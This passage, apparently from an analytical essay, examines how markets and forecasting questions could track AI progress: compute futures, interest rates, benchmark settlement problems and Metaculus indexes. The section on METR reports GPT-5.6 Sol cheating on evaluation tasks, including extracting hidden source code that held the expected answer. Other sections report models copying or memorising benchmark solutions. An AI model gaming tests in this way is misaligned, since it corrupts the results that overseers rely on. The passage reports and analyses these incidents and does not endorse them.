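Most of the data isn't public. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026), the CFTC takes the preliminary view that private deals between companies account for most of the market's value. The hourly rents in the indexes respond quickly to shortages, but big customers agreed to different rates long ago. A large AI company that hedged with CME's contracts might therefore find that its own costs didn't move with the index.

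The size of the compute market is uncertain. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the computing power installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and many of the CFTC's questions are about this rule. It asks whether a provider could move an index by changing its advertised rates, or by shifting its chips to or from a marketplace the index covers. It also asks whether exchanges should have to share information with every marketplace and provider whose prices enter the index, and whether traders should be able to use a contract that settles on data the agency can't inspect.

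These worries are reasonable because the futures market could easily become much bigger than the hourly rental market it is based on. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts and can raise the index by five cents on the settlement day by renting 100,000 GPU-hours at 50 cents above the usual rate. She overpays by $50,000 and makes $365,000 on the futures.

Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indexes of hourly and short-term chip rentals are likely to be manipulated because there is so little trading in those markets. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, thinks compute futures would be useful in principle but also worries about the indexes, since related companies could rent chips to each other to make demand look strong.

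Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, says that Silicon Data's indexes draw on many neoclouds and would be hard to manipulate. He told the CFTC's advisers in August that a long consultation would be a mistake. Wilson knows the indexes well, but DRW has invested in Silicon Data, he co-founded Compute Exchange, and 金融界 reports that DRW plans to trade compute products with three teams. So people who would profit from trading the contracts also have a stake in the company that calculates the settlement price, though it isn't unusual for a trading firm to help build a market.

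The consultation drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Supporters include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argues that without an American market, traders will use scattered platforms or go abroad. That may be true, but a price that anyone can manipulate is of little use to forecasters, wherever the exchange is.

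### What a futures curve would forecast

If the CFTC approves the contracts and the index is sound, compute futures could provide the "window into future AI spending" that CME Group (2026) promises. The CFTC quotes Bandi's stronger claim that they would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy".

Compute futures have an advantage over most commodity futures as a signal of expectations, because compute can't be stored. Anyone can buy gold today and store it for a year, so the one-year futures price stays close to today's price plus interest and storage. Unused GPU-hours can't be saved, so traders can't buy cheap computing time in 2026 and sell it in 2028. The 2028 futures price can therefore reflect what they expect in 2028. Electricity is similar, and the CFTC mentions it as a precedent.

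Still, a futures price isn't a pure forecast:

futures price = expected rent + risk premium

The risk premium is what one side gives up to get rid of its risk, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose everybody expects the H100 to rent for $2.00 in two years. If most of the traders trying to reduce their risk are chip owners and their lenders, they may accept $1.85 to protect themselves from a crash, a premium of minus 15 cents. If most are AI companies worried about a shortage, they may pay $2.15. The two prices differ by 16%, even though the expected rent is the same.

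Analysts could estimate the average premium by comparing futures prices with the rents that followed, but this requires a long history, and compute futures have none. Even three years of monthly contracts would provide fewer independent observations than the number of contracts suggests, because one surprise in the chip market would affect many of them at once. The premium may also change as more lenders or more AI companies start hedging.

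Subtracting the premium would leave the expected rent, which depends on both supply and demand. Suppose customers want this many million H100-hours a day:

140 − 16 × rent

If owners have 100 million hours a day to rent out and will take whatever price they can get, the rent settles at $2.50, where demand is 140 − 16 × 2.50 = 100 million hours. Three different events could each lower the rent to $2.00.

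| Event | Change in the sum | Rent | Meaning for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns out less useful than companies hoped | Demand falls to 132 − 16 × rent | $2.00 | Disappointing progress |
| New factories produce more chips | Supply rises to 108 million hours | $2.00 | More computing power for the same work |
| A better chip takes over some of the H100's work | Demand for H100s falls to 132 − 16 × rent | $2.00 | More computing power, probably faster progress |

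A trader who knew only the futures price couldn't tell these apart. The second contract would help a little. If the H100's price fell and the B200's held steady, weak demand for AI in general probably wouldn't be the cause. But a chip better than both would lower both prices, as weak demand would. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so the prices of its longest-dated futures would mostly reflect how fast an ageing chip loses value.

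Better software is another complication because it can push chip rents up or down. Suppose an advance lets every chip do twice as much work, which halves the cost of running AI at current rents. If that makes people want four times as much AI, demand for chips goes up and rents rise by 41%. If it makes them want only 41% more AI, many chips sit idle until rents halve. Both figures assume a fixed number of chips and demand that responds to price at the same rate throughout.

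CME's "window into future AI spending" has a similar problem, because spending is price times quantity and the futures give only the price. If the rent for a chip drops from $2.50 to $2.00 an hour while the number of hours rented grows by half, spending rises 20%.

The curve would be more useful alongside other figures, such as chip shipments, the amount of computing power in use and the prices AI companies charge. Falling rents would suggest weak demand if few new chips were shipping and usage was flat, but not if shipments were booming. Lenders could use the price on its own, since a bank that has lent money against H100s cares about their value regardless of why it fell.

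### Trading the output of AI

Some supporters of compute futures also want "intelligence futures", which are contracts on what AI produces. One contract might cover a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a model as good as GPT-5, and another might cover 100 hours of expert-level legal analysis. AI companies could sell these contracts to secure some income before spending billions on data centres, and businesses could buy them to lock in their AI costs.

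Comparing futures prices for chip rental with those for GPT-5-level output could resolve some of the ambiguity in the compute curve. If chip rental prices stayed the same but output prices collapsed, traders would be expecting AI companies to get much more out of each chip. If both prices rose, traders would probably be expecting strong demand.

Defining the unit is the hard part. Barrels of oil from different fields are decent substitutes after an adjustment for quality, but tokens from different models are much less alike. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million of them to review a contract, while model B costs $20 per million but uses only 200,000. The review costs $10 with A and $4 with B, even though B's tokens are twice the price.

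A futures contract on tokens from a model "as good as GPT-5" needs a test for that standard, and any test will run into problems over a few years. Developers might train cheap models that pass it but are worse at everything else. OpenAI might withdraw GPT-5, leaving nothing to compare new models with. Pricing a finished task, such as an expert-level legal analysis, avoids counting tokens, but someone then has to judge whether the analysis is expert-level, and lawyers disagree about that even when humans write it.

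The unit would also become steadily less informative about AI progress. If AI keeps improving, GPT-5-level output should become very cheap, and its price will measure the cost of an old capability without showing whether companies have developed new ones. A forecaster would want a contract on the best output available in 2029, but nobody can define that output today.

Exchanges are moving partway towards the idea. The CFTC mentions that compute contracts could be based on a given volume of tokens. ICE's chief executive, Jeffrey Sprecher, describes electricity and perhaps chips as the input to computing and tokens as the output, and suspects people will end up trading somewhere along that chain.

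### Share prices measure profits

Shares already trade in enormous volumes, so thin markets and easily manipulated indexes are less of a worry. The price of a share depends on the profits that investors expect the company to make, and on the return they demand for waiting and taking risks. In the simplest model,

share price = next year's payout / (required return − growth rate)

With a payout of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, a share is worth $125. Suppose investors now expect AI to speed up the whole economy, which adds three percentage points to the company's growth. If the required return also rises by three points, for reasons that apply to bonds as well, the share is still worth $125. If the required return rises by three points but growth rises by only one, because competitors capture most of the gains, the share price falls by a third, to $83, even though investors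 may have become much more optimistic about AI.

Nvidia is the company people most often use as a stand-in for AI progress. On 27 January 2025, its shares fell 17%, losing nearly $600 billion in market value, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that apparently took far less computing power to build than investors had thought necessary. This advance in AI led investors to lower their estimates of Nvidia's future profits, but probably not to expect slower AI progress.

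Comparing share prices across companies can show which ones investors expect to gain from AI. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4 percentage points a day. Investors evidently thought the technology mattered for profits, but the result can't show when they expected AI to reach any particular level of ability.

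The big cloud companies' spending gives a rough idea of the profits they hope for. Kutler reproduces a Goldman Sachs estimate that they will invest $1.019 trillion in 2026. If the equipment lasted five years and the companies wanted a 10% annual return, this one year's investment would have to earn about $270 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because buildings last longer than chips. Earnings on that scale would make AI one of the largest industries in the world, but they wouldn't require AI to do most human work or the wider economy to grow much faster.

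### The interest-rate argument

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a broader signal that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 and develop in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that these rates would be high if people expected AI to transform the world soon, whether they expected the transformation to be wonderful or fatal.

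People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and may prefer to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer more interest. A standard model in economics gives

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The parameter θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, θ at 1 and growth of 1.5%, the interest rate is 2.5%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. With growth still at 1.5%, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 7.5%.

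Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the growth half of the argument with data from many countries, which show that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. If the argument is right, anyone who is sure that transformative AI is close, and that bond prices don't yet reflect it, could bet on rates rising. They would profit as soon as other traders agreed, without having to wait for the AI itself.

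Nobody is certain about AI, so the effect of a mere chance matters more than these examples suggest. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond matures, AI will make its owner either so rich that the repayment hardly matters or too dead to collect it. The repayment is then valuable to her only in the other futures, so she will pay only 1 − p times the usual price. If the bond makes a single payment after T years, its yearly interest rate rises by

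−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 5.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are close to the largest effects the model allows, because they assume that the bond becomes worthless to its owner in every transformed future. A 50% chance that AI raises growth to 10% a year for the second half of the decade would add about 1.9 points to the 10-year rate instead of 6.9.

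One objection is that the average person's consumption may not be what determines interest rates. If the gains from AI went mainly to the owners of a few companies, everybody else might fear for their jobs and save more, which would push rates down. Bonds would then be a form of insurance against automation. The model can account for this, but then it no longer clearly predicts that advanced AI means higher rates.

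Another objection is that central banks, government deficits and pension funds strongly affect bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI, so a trader could be right about AI and still lose money for years. Bond traders may also not have thought hard about AI, in which case low rates would reflect that oversight. This becomes harder to believe as AI takes up more of the financial news.

Looking at the days around AI announcements removes some of the other influences on asset prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studis US bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates moved substantially, falling on average and staying lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or vast wealth, less likely.

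This makes it harder to use interest rates as a simple gauge of AI optimism. Investors may have expected even better models, since prices should respond only to surprises. The releases may also have made people worry about their jobs. The average could partly reflect chance, because there were few major releases in those two years and other economic news arrived in the weeks that followed.

Interest rates put a rough upper limit on how likely investors think an AI transformation is. In 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. If investors had seen a 50% chance of the extreme kind of transformation within ten years, AI would have accounted for 6.9 percentage points of the 10-year rate. The rate without AI would then have been about −5%, which is hard to believe. A 10% chance would imply a rate without AI of about 1%, which is plausible.

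The 30-year real rate is consistent with much higher probabilities of AGI. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If investors agreed, and thought AGI would have such extreme effects, AI would account for 1.7 points of the 30-year rate. The remaining 0.8% is close to the rate for much of the 2010s. But this doesn't show that investors agree. Most of the rise in real rates since 2021 happened before ChatGPT came out, while central banks were fighting inflation, and the whole 2.5% could easily be unrelated to AI.

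## How AI questions are settled, and why settlement fails

Chip rents and bond prices respond to many things besides AI. A question like "Will an AI model score 70% on this test by December?" avoids that problem, but somebody still has to decide how it came out, and they can get it wrong. A careful forecaster allows for this. If she believes an event has probability p, and thinks there is a chance e that the question will resolve the wrong way, she should forecast

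p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If the chance of wrong settlement, e, is 5%, a belief of 95% becomes a forecast of about 90%, and a belief of 1% becomes a forecast of 5.9%, most of which is the chance of a settlement error. Settlement errors therefore most distort forecasts of rare events, including the disasters governments most want early warning of.

### One model, two scores

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes the two harnesses used for the model's two scores. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden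 reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

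With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score, which suggests that what the model could remember affected its score on this test far more than how long it reasoned.

Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it is better for comparing them. The adapter is closer to what a paying customer gets. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look much weaker than it was. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

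Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is a fairer comparison and still a huge jump.

Suppose a question didn't name a harness, and a forecaster gave an 80% chance that some model would pass 90% by the end of September. Her Brier score would depend on which result the question's author later chose to use. The adapter result would give her 0.04, an excellent score, and the Standard result would give her 0.64, a poor one.

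### Mistakes in the answer key

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but many still had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version a month later, after human checks. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

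backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The corrections would probably not have changed the answer to a question about which company was ahead, but they could have changed the answer to whether any model would reach a given score from No to Yes, even if no one had released a new model. The difference between a FrontierMath score from 2025 and one from late 2026 therefore reflects both real progress and corrections to the test.

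Errors in the answer key matter more when a test is small. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 it keeps private. Each of these is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so one wrong answer in the key can decide a close question.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had already been repaired once. Each task gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 such tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, found at least 59.4% of them faulty. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct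 fix that uses another name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test, were faulty. If no one could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The record was then 80.9%, only about three percentage points below that limit.

The bug reports and their fixes are public, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the bug report left out. By early 2026, whether a model would reach 90% depended partly on what was in its training data.

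OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher had found 200 of the tasks broken (27%), while engineers working separately had found 249 (34%).

A model can score 80.3% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because a broken task can be too easy as well as impossible. Its tests may miss part of the job and let an incomplete fix pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' own histories, which is why the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test. Faults can therefore push scores up or down, so nobody can correct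 an old score by simple subtraction.

### Running out of long tasks

A test can also stop working when models become too capable for it to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, it also detected cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same harness.

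| What METR does with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The standard method of counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. Counting cheating as success is clearly too generous. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval reached 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

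METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. A question on Sol's time horizon would have had a definite answer, 11.3 hours, if its rules had specified METR's standard method. That is lower than the "at least 16 hours" METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that Sol was the weaker model.

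### Choosing the version that voters like

Companies can influence some of the results that rank their models. The monthly "best AI model" contracts depend on users' votes on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

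The highest of several scores tends to be too high because of luck. Suppose a company submits N equally good versions of a model, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest rating will be too high by about 1.5σ if N is 10, and by about 2σ if N is 27. With a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 points, σ is about 10, so luck adds about 15 points with 10 versions and about 20 with 27.

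Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It also calculated that a company gains only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena dismissed the paper's simulated gains because they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. The simulation is weak evidence anyway, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

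But new votes remove only the part of a company's lead that came from luck. If the company picks the version whose style voters prefer, that advantage will last, even if the version is no better at mathematics or programming. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That may be true for someone betting on the votes, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the price as a forecast of which company has the most capable AI.

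Meta customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick it put on Arena's leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison 2025). Arena has since tightened its rules. As of October 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. A model that Arena tested privately gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. Companies can still test several versions privately, though. Singh and colleagues proposed two stronger remedies, publishing every score and setting a fixed limit on private versions, but the rules include neither.

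Contracts on the same leaderboard can use different rules. Two contracts depended on which company led Arena's table at noon in New York on 31 October 2025. The one in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October* used the scores with "style control" off, while Polymarket's contract on Microsoft used the scores with it on. Style control adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting, so the two tables can have different leaders. Both contracts settled ties by alphabetical order, which would have favoured Google over xAI.

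Arena also changes its method while contracts are running. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison and corrected for two biases in those votes, one of which favoured whichever model appeared on the left. Arena had good reasons and expected only slight shifts, but these can reverse the order of two companies that are nearly level.

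### Two rules for AGI

Metaculus and Polymarket both have questions about AGI, but the rules have almost nothing in common. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires a single system that can

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human and can send it text, images and audio;
- put together a complicated model car from the instructions, when connected to suitable robot hardware;
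- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Polymarket's contract requires only that OpenAI announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. An AI could satisfy one set of rules and fail the other.

| Imaginary event in 2026 | Metaculus question | Polymarket contract |
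|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI: a model that can do any office job but can't control a robot | Not yet | Yes |
| Google demonstrates a system that passes all four tests | Resolves | No |
| OpenAI demonstrates such a system but declines to call it AGI | Resolves | No |

The Metaculus question is a much better guide to what AI can do, but it depends heavily on robotics. An AI that had automated most scientific research might still fail because it couldn't attach a small plastic wheel. The rules also accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, so a company's own claim could settle this question too.

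Polymarket's condition looks simpler but may be no clearer. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Live Science reported the company's claim that "we've entered the AGI era". Traders could reasonably disagree about whether that was an announcement of AGI or a slogan. ARC Prize, whose test produced the 99.9% score, says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and neither question includes that criterion.

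### What better rules would cost

The easiest way to improve a question is to name the exact benchmark version and harness. "At least 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2, as measured by Epoch AI" leaves much less room for argument than "at least 90% on FrontierMath". However, a precise question can become irrelevant. Epoch AI has kept the first version of FrontierMath available, but a question tied to it would now reward people for predicting how models score against a faulty answer key.

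A question can also name a fallback in case its main source fails. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* stays open if Arena's site is down at the deadline, and uses another source if the leaderboard disappears for good. The rule doesn't name that source, so traders have to guess. Naming one in advance helps, but the named source can fail too. When SWE-bench Verified got too easy, the Center for AI Safety switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, which it expected to give a clearer signal, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI also recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later withdrew its support. Scores on the two tests aren't interchangeable either, so a question that switched tests would also need a new threshold.

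Independent testers would reduce the companies' influence over results, but testing is expensive and depends on access. ARC Prize reports Astra's results for 12 combinations of harness and reasoning effort, which together cost about $359,000 to run. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI also paid to develop FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

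Human judges can deal with cases that no rule covers, such as whether "the AGI era" counts as AGI. Under Metaculus's rules, disputes about its AGI question go to a vote by the author and two AI experts. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology, as they did with LEAP's panel vote. Judges also disagree, even about narrow technical matters. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro found 49 more broken tasks than the AI agents and researcher did.

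A question can also depend on several measures at once, for example by resolving Yes if at least two out of three tests pass their thresholds. If each test independently has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The rule cuts the risk of a wrong result by almost three-quarters, but only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro would have been a bad pair because both took their tasks from existing software projects and shared many faults.

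## Building an index from many questions

A rule that needs two out of three tests still answers a narrow yes-or-no question. Policymakers usually care about something broader, such as whether the world would be ready for AGI, and no benchmark can settle that. In January 2025 Metaculus began combining forecasts on several narrow questions into a single number, which it calls an index. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) illustrates the motive with Alibaba's Qwen model, whose rank on a leaderboard is easy to check but reveals little about how China's AI is doing overall.

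### The AGI 2030 Readiness Index

Metaculus drew up its first index at a workshop during The Curve in November 2024. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. They then criticised each other's suggestions, sharpened the wording and looked for questions that overlapped as little as possible. Each participant divided ten points among the questions, and eight questions received the most points.

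A public list of AI safety incidents tied for first place with legislation that would make AI companies follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be more transparent. Metaculus published the index while it was still finalising another question, on whether a global treaty would share out the benefits of AI before 2 January 2030.

Each question also has a sign, so a Yes raises the index if the outcome is good and lowers it if the outcome is bad. The index can therefore lie anywhere between −100 and 100. Its page on Metaculus shows the current value, the change over the past week and the weight of each question. The chart in Hickman's announcement uses made-up data and is not a forecast.

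The index measures what Metaculus calls "societal, technological, and regulatory preparedness" rather than AI capability, so it could rise in a year when AI models hardly improved. It could also rise after a serious AI accident, which might frighten legislators into passing laws that count toward the index.

The questions don't quite match the prompt. Workshop participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but the treaty question, for example, doesn't include that assumption. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She gives an audit law an 80% chance of passing if AGI is that close and a 42.5% chance if it isn't. Her overall forecast for the law is then 50%, which counts as neutral, even though she would answer 80% to the question in the index's title.

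### What the weights do

Hickman calls the index a weighted average of its questions, without spelling out the arithmetic. The simplest formula that fits her description is

index = 100 × [w₁(2p₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(2pₙ − 1)] / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Here p is the probability of a Yes, and w is the question's weight, which is negative for a bad outcome. The term 2p − 1 converts a probability of 0% to −1, 50% to 0 and 100% to +1.

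Take an invented index with three questions. An audit law has a weight of 4 and a probability of 30%, a public incident list has a weight of 3 and a probability of 60%, and a serious AI accident has a weight of −3 and a probability of 70%. The index is then

100 × [4 × (−0.4) + 3 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.4] / 10 = −22

| Change to the invented index | Value |
|---|---|
| None | −22 |
| Weights become 2, 5 and −3 | −10 |
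| The accident counts as good for preparedness | +2 |
| A treaty question joins, with a weight of 2 and a probability of 5% | −33 |

The forecasts are the same in all of these rows. If the signs stay the same, the choice of weights alone could put the index anywhere from −40 ("badly prepared") to +20 ("fairly well prepared"). A different group at the workshop could easily have produced different weights. Hickman accepts this and hopes readers will argue about the weights. An index maker could help by publishing the value under several plausible sets of weights, so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes.

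An index value near zero is ambiguous even when everybody accepts the weights. Every question could have a 50% probability, or half the good outcomes could be certain and the other half impossible. A planner would want to know which, because in the second case no uncertainty remains and waiting would reveal nothing new.

*Mathematical Formulas & Methodology* describes a tool that builds indexes from Kalshi's markets, and it gives the formula explicitly. The index runs from 0 to 100, and p is replaced with 1 − p for bad outcomes. On that scale the invented index would be 39 instead of −22, which sounds much less alarming although the information is identical.

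The same tool gives more weight to markets that will resolve soon. By default, a market's weight halves for every 60 days left until it resolves, so one that resolves in two months counts about 34 times as much as one that resolves in a year. An alternative setting with a gentler curve lowers that ratio to about 3.5. The default may suit a trader following this season's news, but it would be a poor choice for an index about 2030, because a few short-term questions would outweigh all the others.

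### The other indexes

By July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes. The AI Diffusion Index has 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030, and the U.S. Democracy Threat Index has 40. Hickman's announcement had also promised a China Capabilities Index, with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and an AI for Public Good index. Neither was on the list, so Metaculus had probably dropped them, though it may have renamed or archived them. The China index would have been the only one of the group about capability.

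The AI Diffusion Index is about how fast AI spreads, so a high value isn't necessarily good news. Fast adoption could mean that hospitals are using AI to catch diseases earlier, or that companies are installing systems they can't control. Because the index has 21 questions, it depends less on any one of them than the Readiness Index does. With equal weights, a question that went from 50% to a certain Yes would move the Diffusion Index by about 5 points and the Readiness Index by 12.5.

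More questions also need more forecasters. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), a question contributed by its AI Diffusion community, showed an estimate that 75.4% would call their deployment "mature" in 2029, based on forecasts from only three people. With so few forecasters, Metaculus' recency weighting becomes a weakness. If two newcomers entered the same probability on a yes-or-no question that already had three forecasts, they would have about 57% of the total weight and could set the weighted median by themselves.

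The business question's 75.4% is a share of business leaders, not a probability, so it can't serve as p in the formula. An index maker has to convert it first, for example by asking for the probability that the share will exceed half. The choice of threshold then affects the index much as a weight does.

### Which questions would change a forecast?

Votes at a workshop show which questions people find important. Hickman had earlier worked on a more disciplined method, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The method is to start with one large question like this and look for earlier events that would change people's answers to it.

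The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They could combine events with "and" or "or". Their answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how an event would change the forecast of the final outcome. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

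McCaslin and colleagues used those answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve her score on the large question. They measured the improvement with the logarithmic score. If she believes the large event has probability p, she expects a log loss of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Say she gives the large event a 10% chance, so her expected log loss is 0.325. A smaller event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. (These fit together, since 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%.) Her expected log loss after learning the answer is

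0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281

The value of information is the difference, 0.044. Dividing by the original 0.325 gives 13.6%, the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. This percentage makes people easier to compare, because someone nearly sure about the large question can't gain much from any answer.

A question about a shocking event can have little value if the event is very unlikely. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening but would raise the same forecaster's estimate from 10% to 90%. Knowing whether it will happen would remove only about 0.5% of her uncertainty, because the answer will almost certainly be No.

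| Question, with its source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? (interviews) | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take away basic rights or services from many people? (interviews) | 3.55% |
| Will deep learning reach a given level of revenue? (interviews) | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core problem of controlling superintelligence? (forecasting platform) | 0.28% |

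The platform question in the table was the best of ten popular ones the team chose for comparison. Nine of the 13 interview questions compared beat all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

Part of that lead is unsurprising, because the interviewees were looking for questions relevant to extinction and the platforms' users weren't. The evidence is also thin, since there were only eight forecasters and some of the estimates were made in a minute or less. Nobody can yet check whether people would change their minds as much as they predict. Metaculus opened ten of the questions to the public in August 2024, in a series that runs to 2100.

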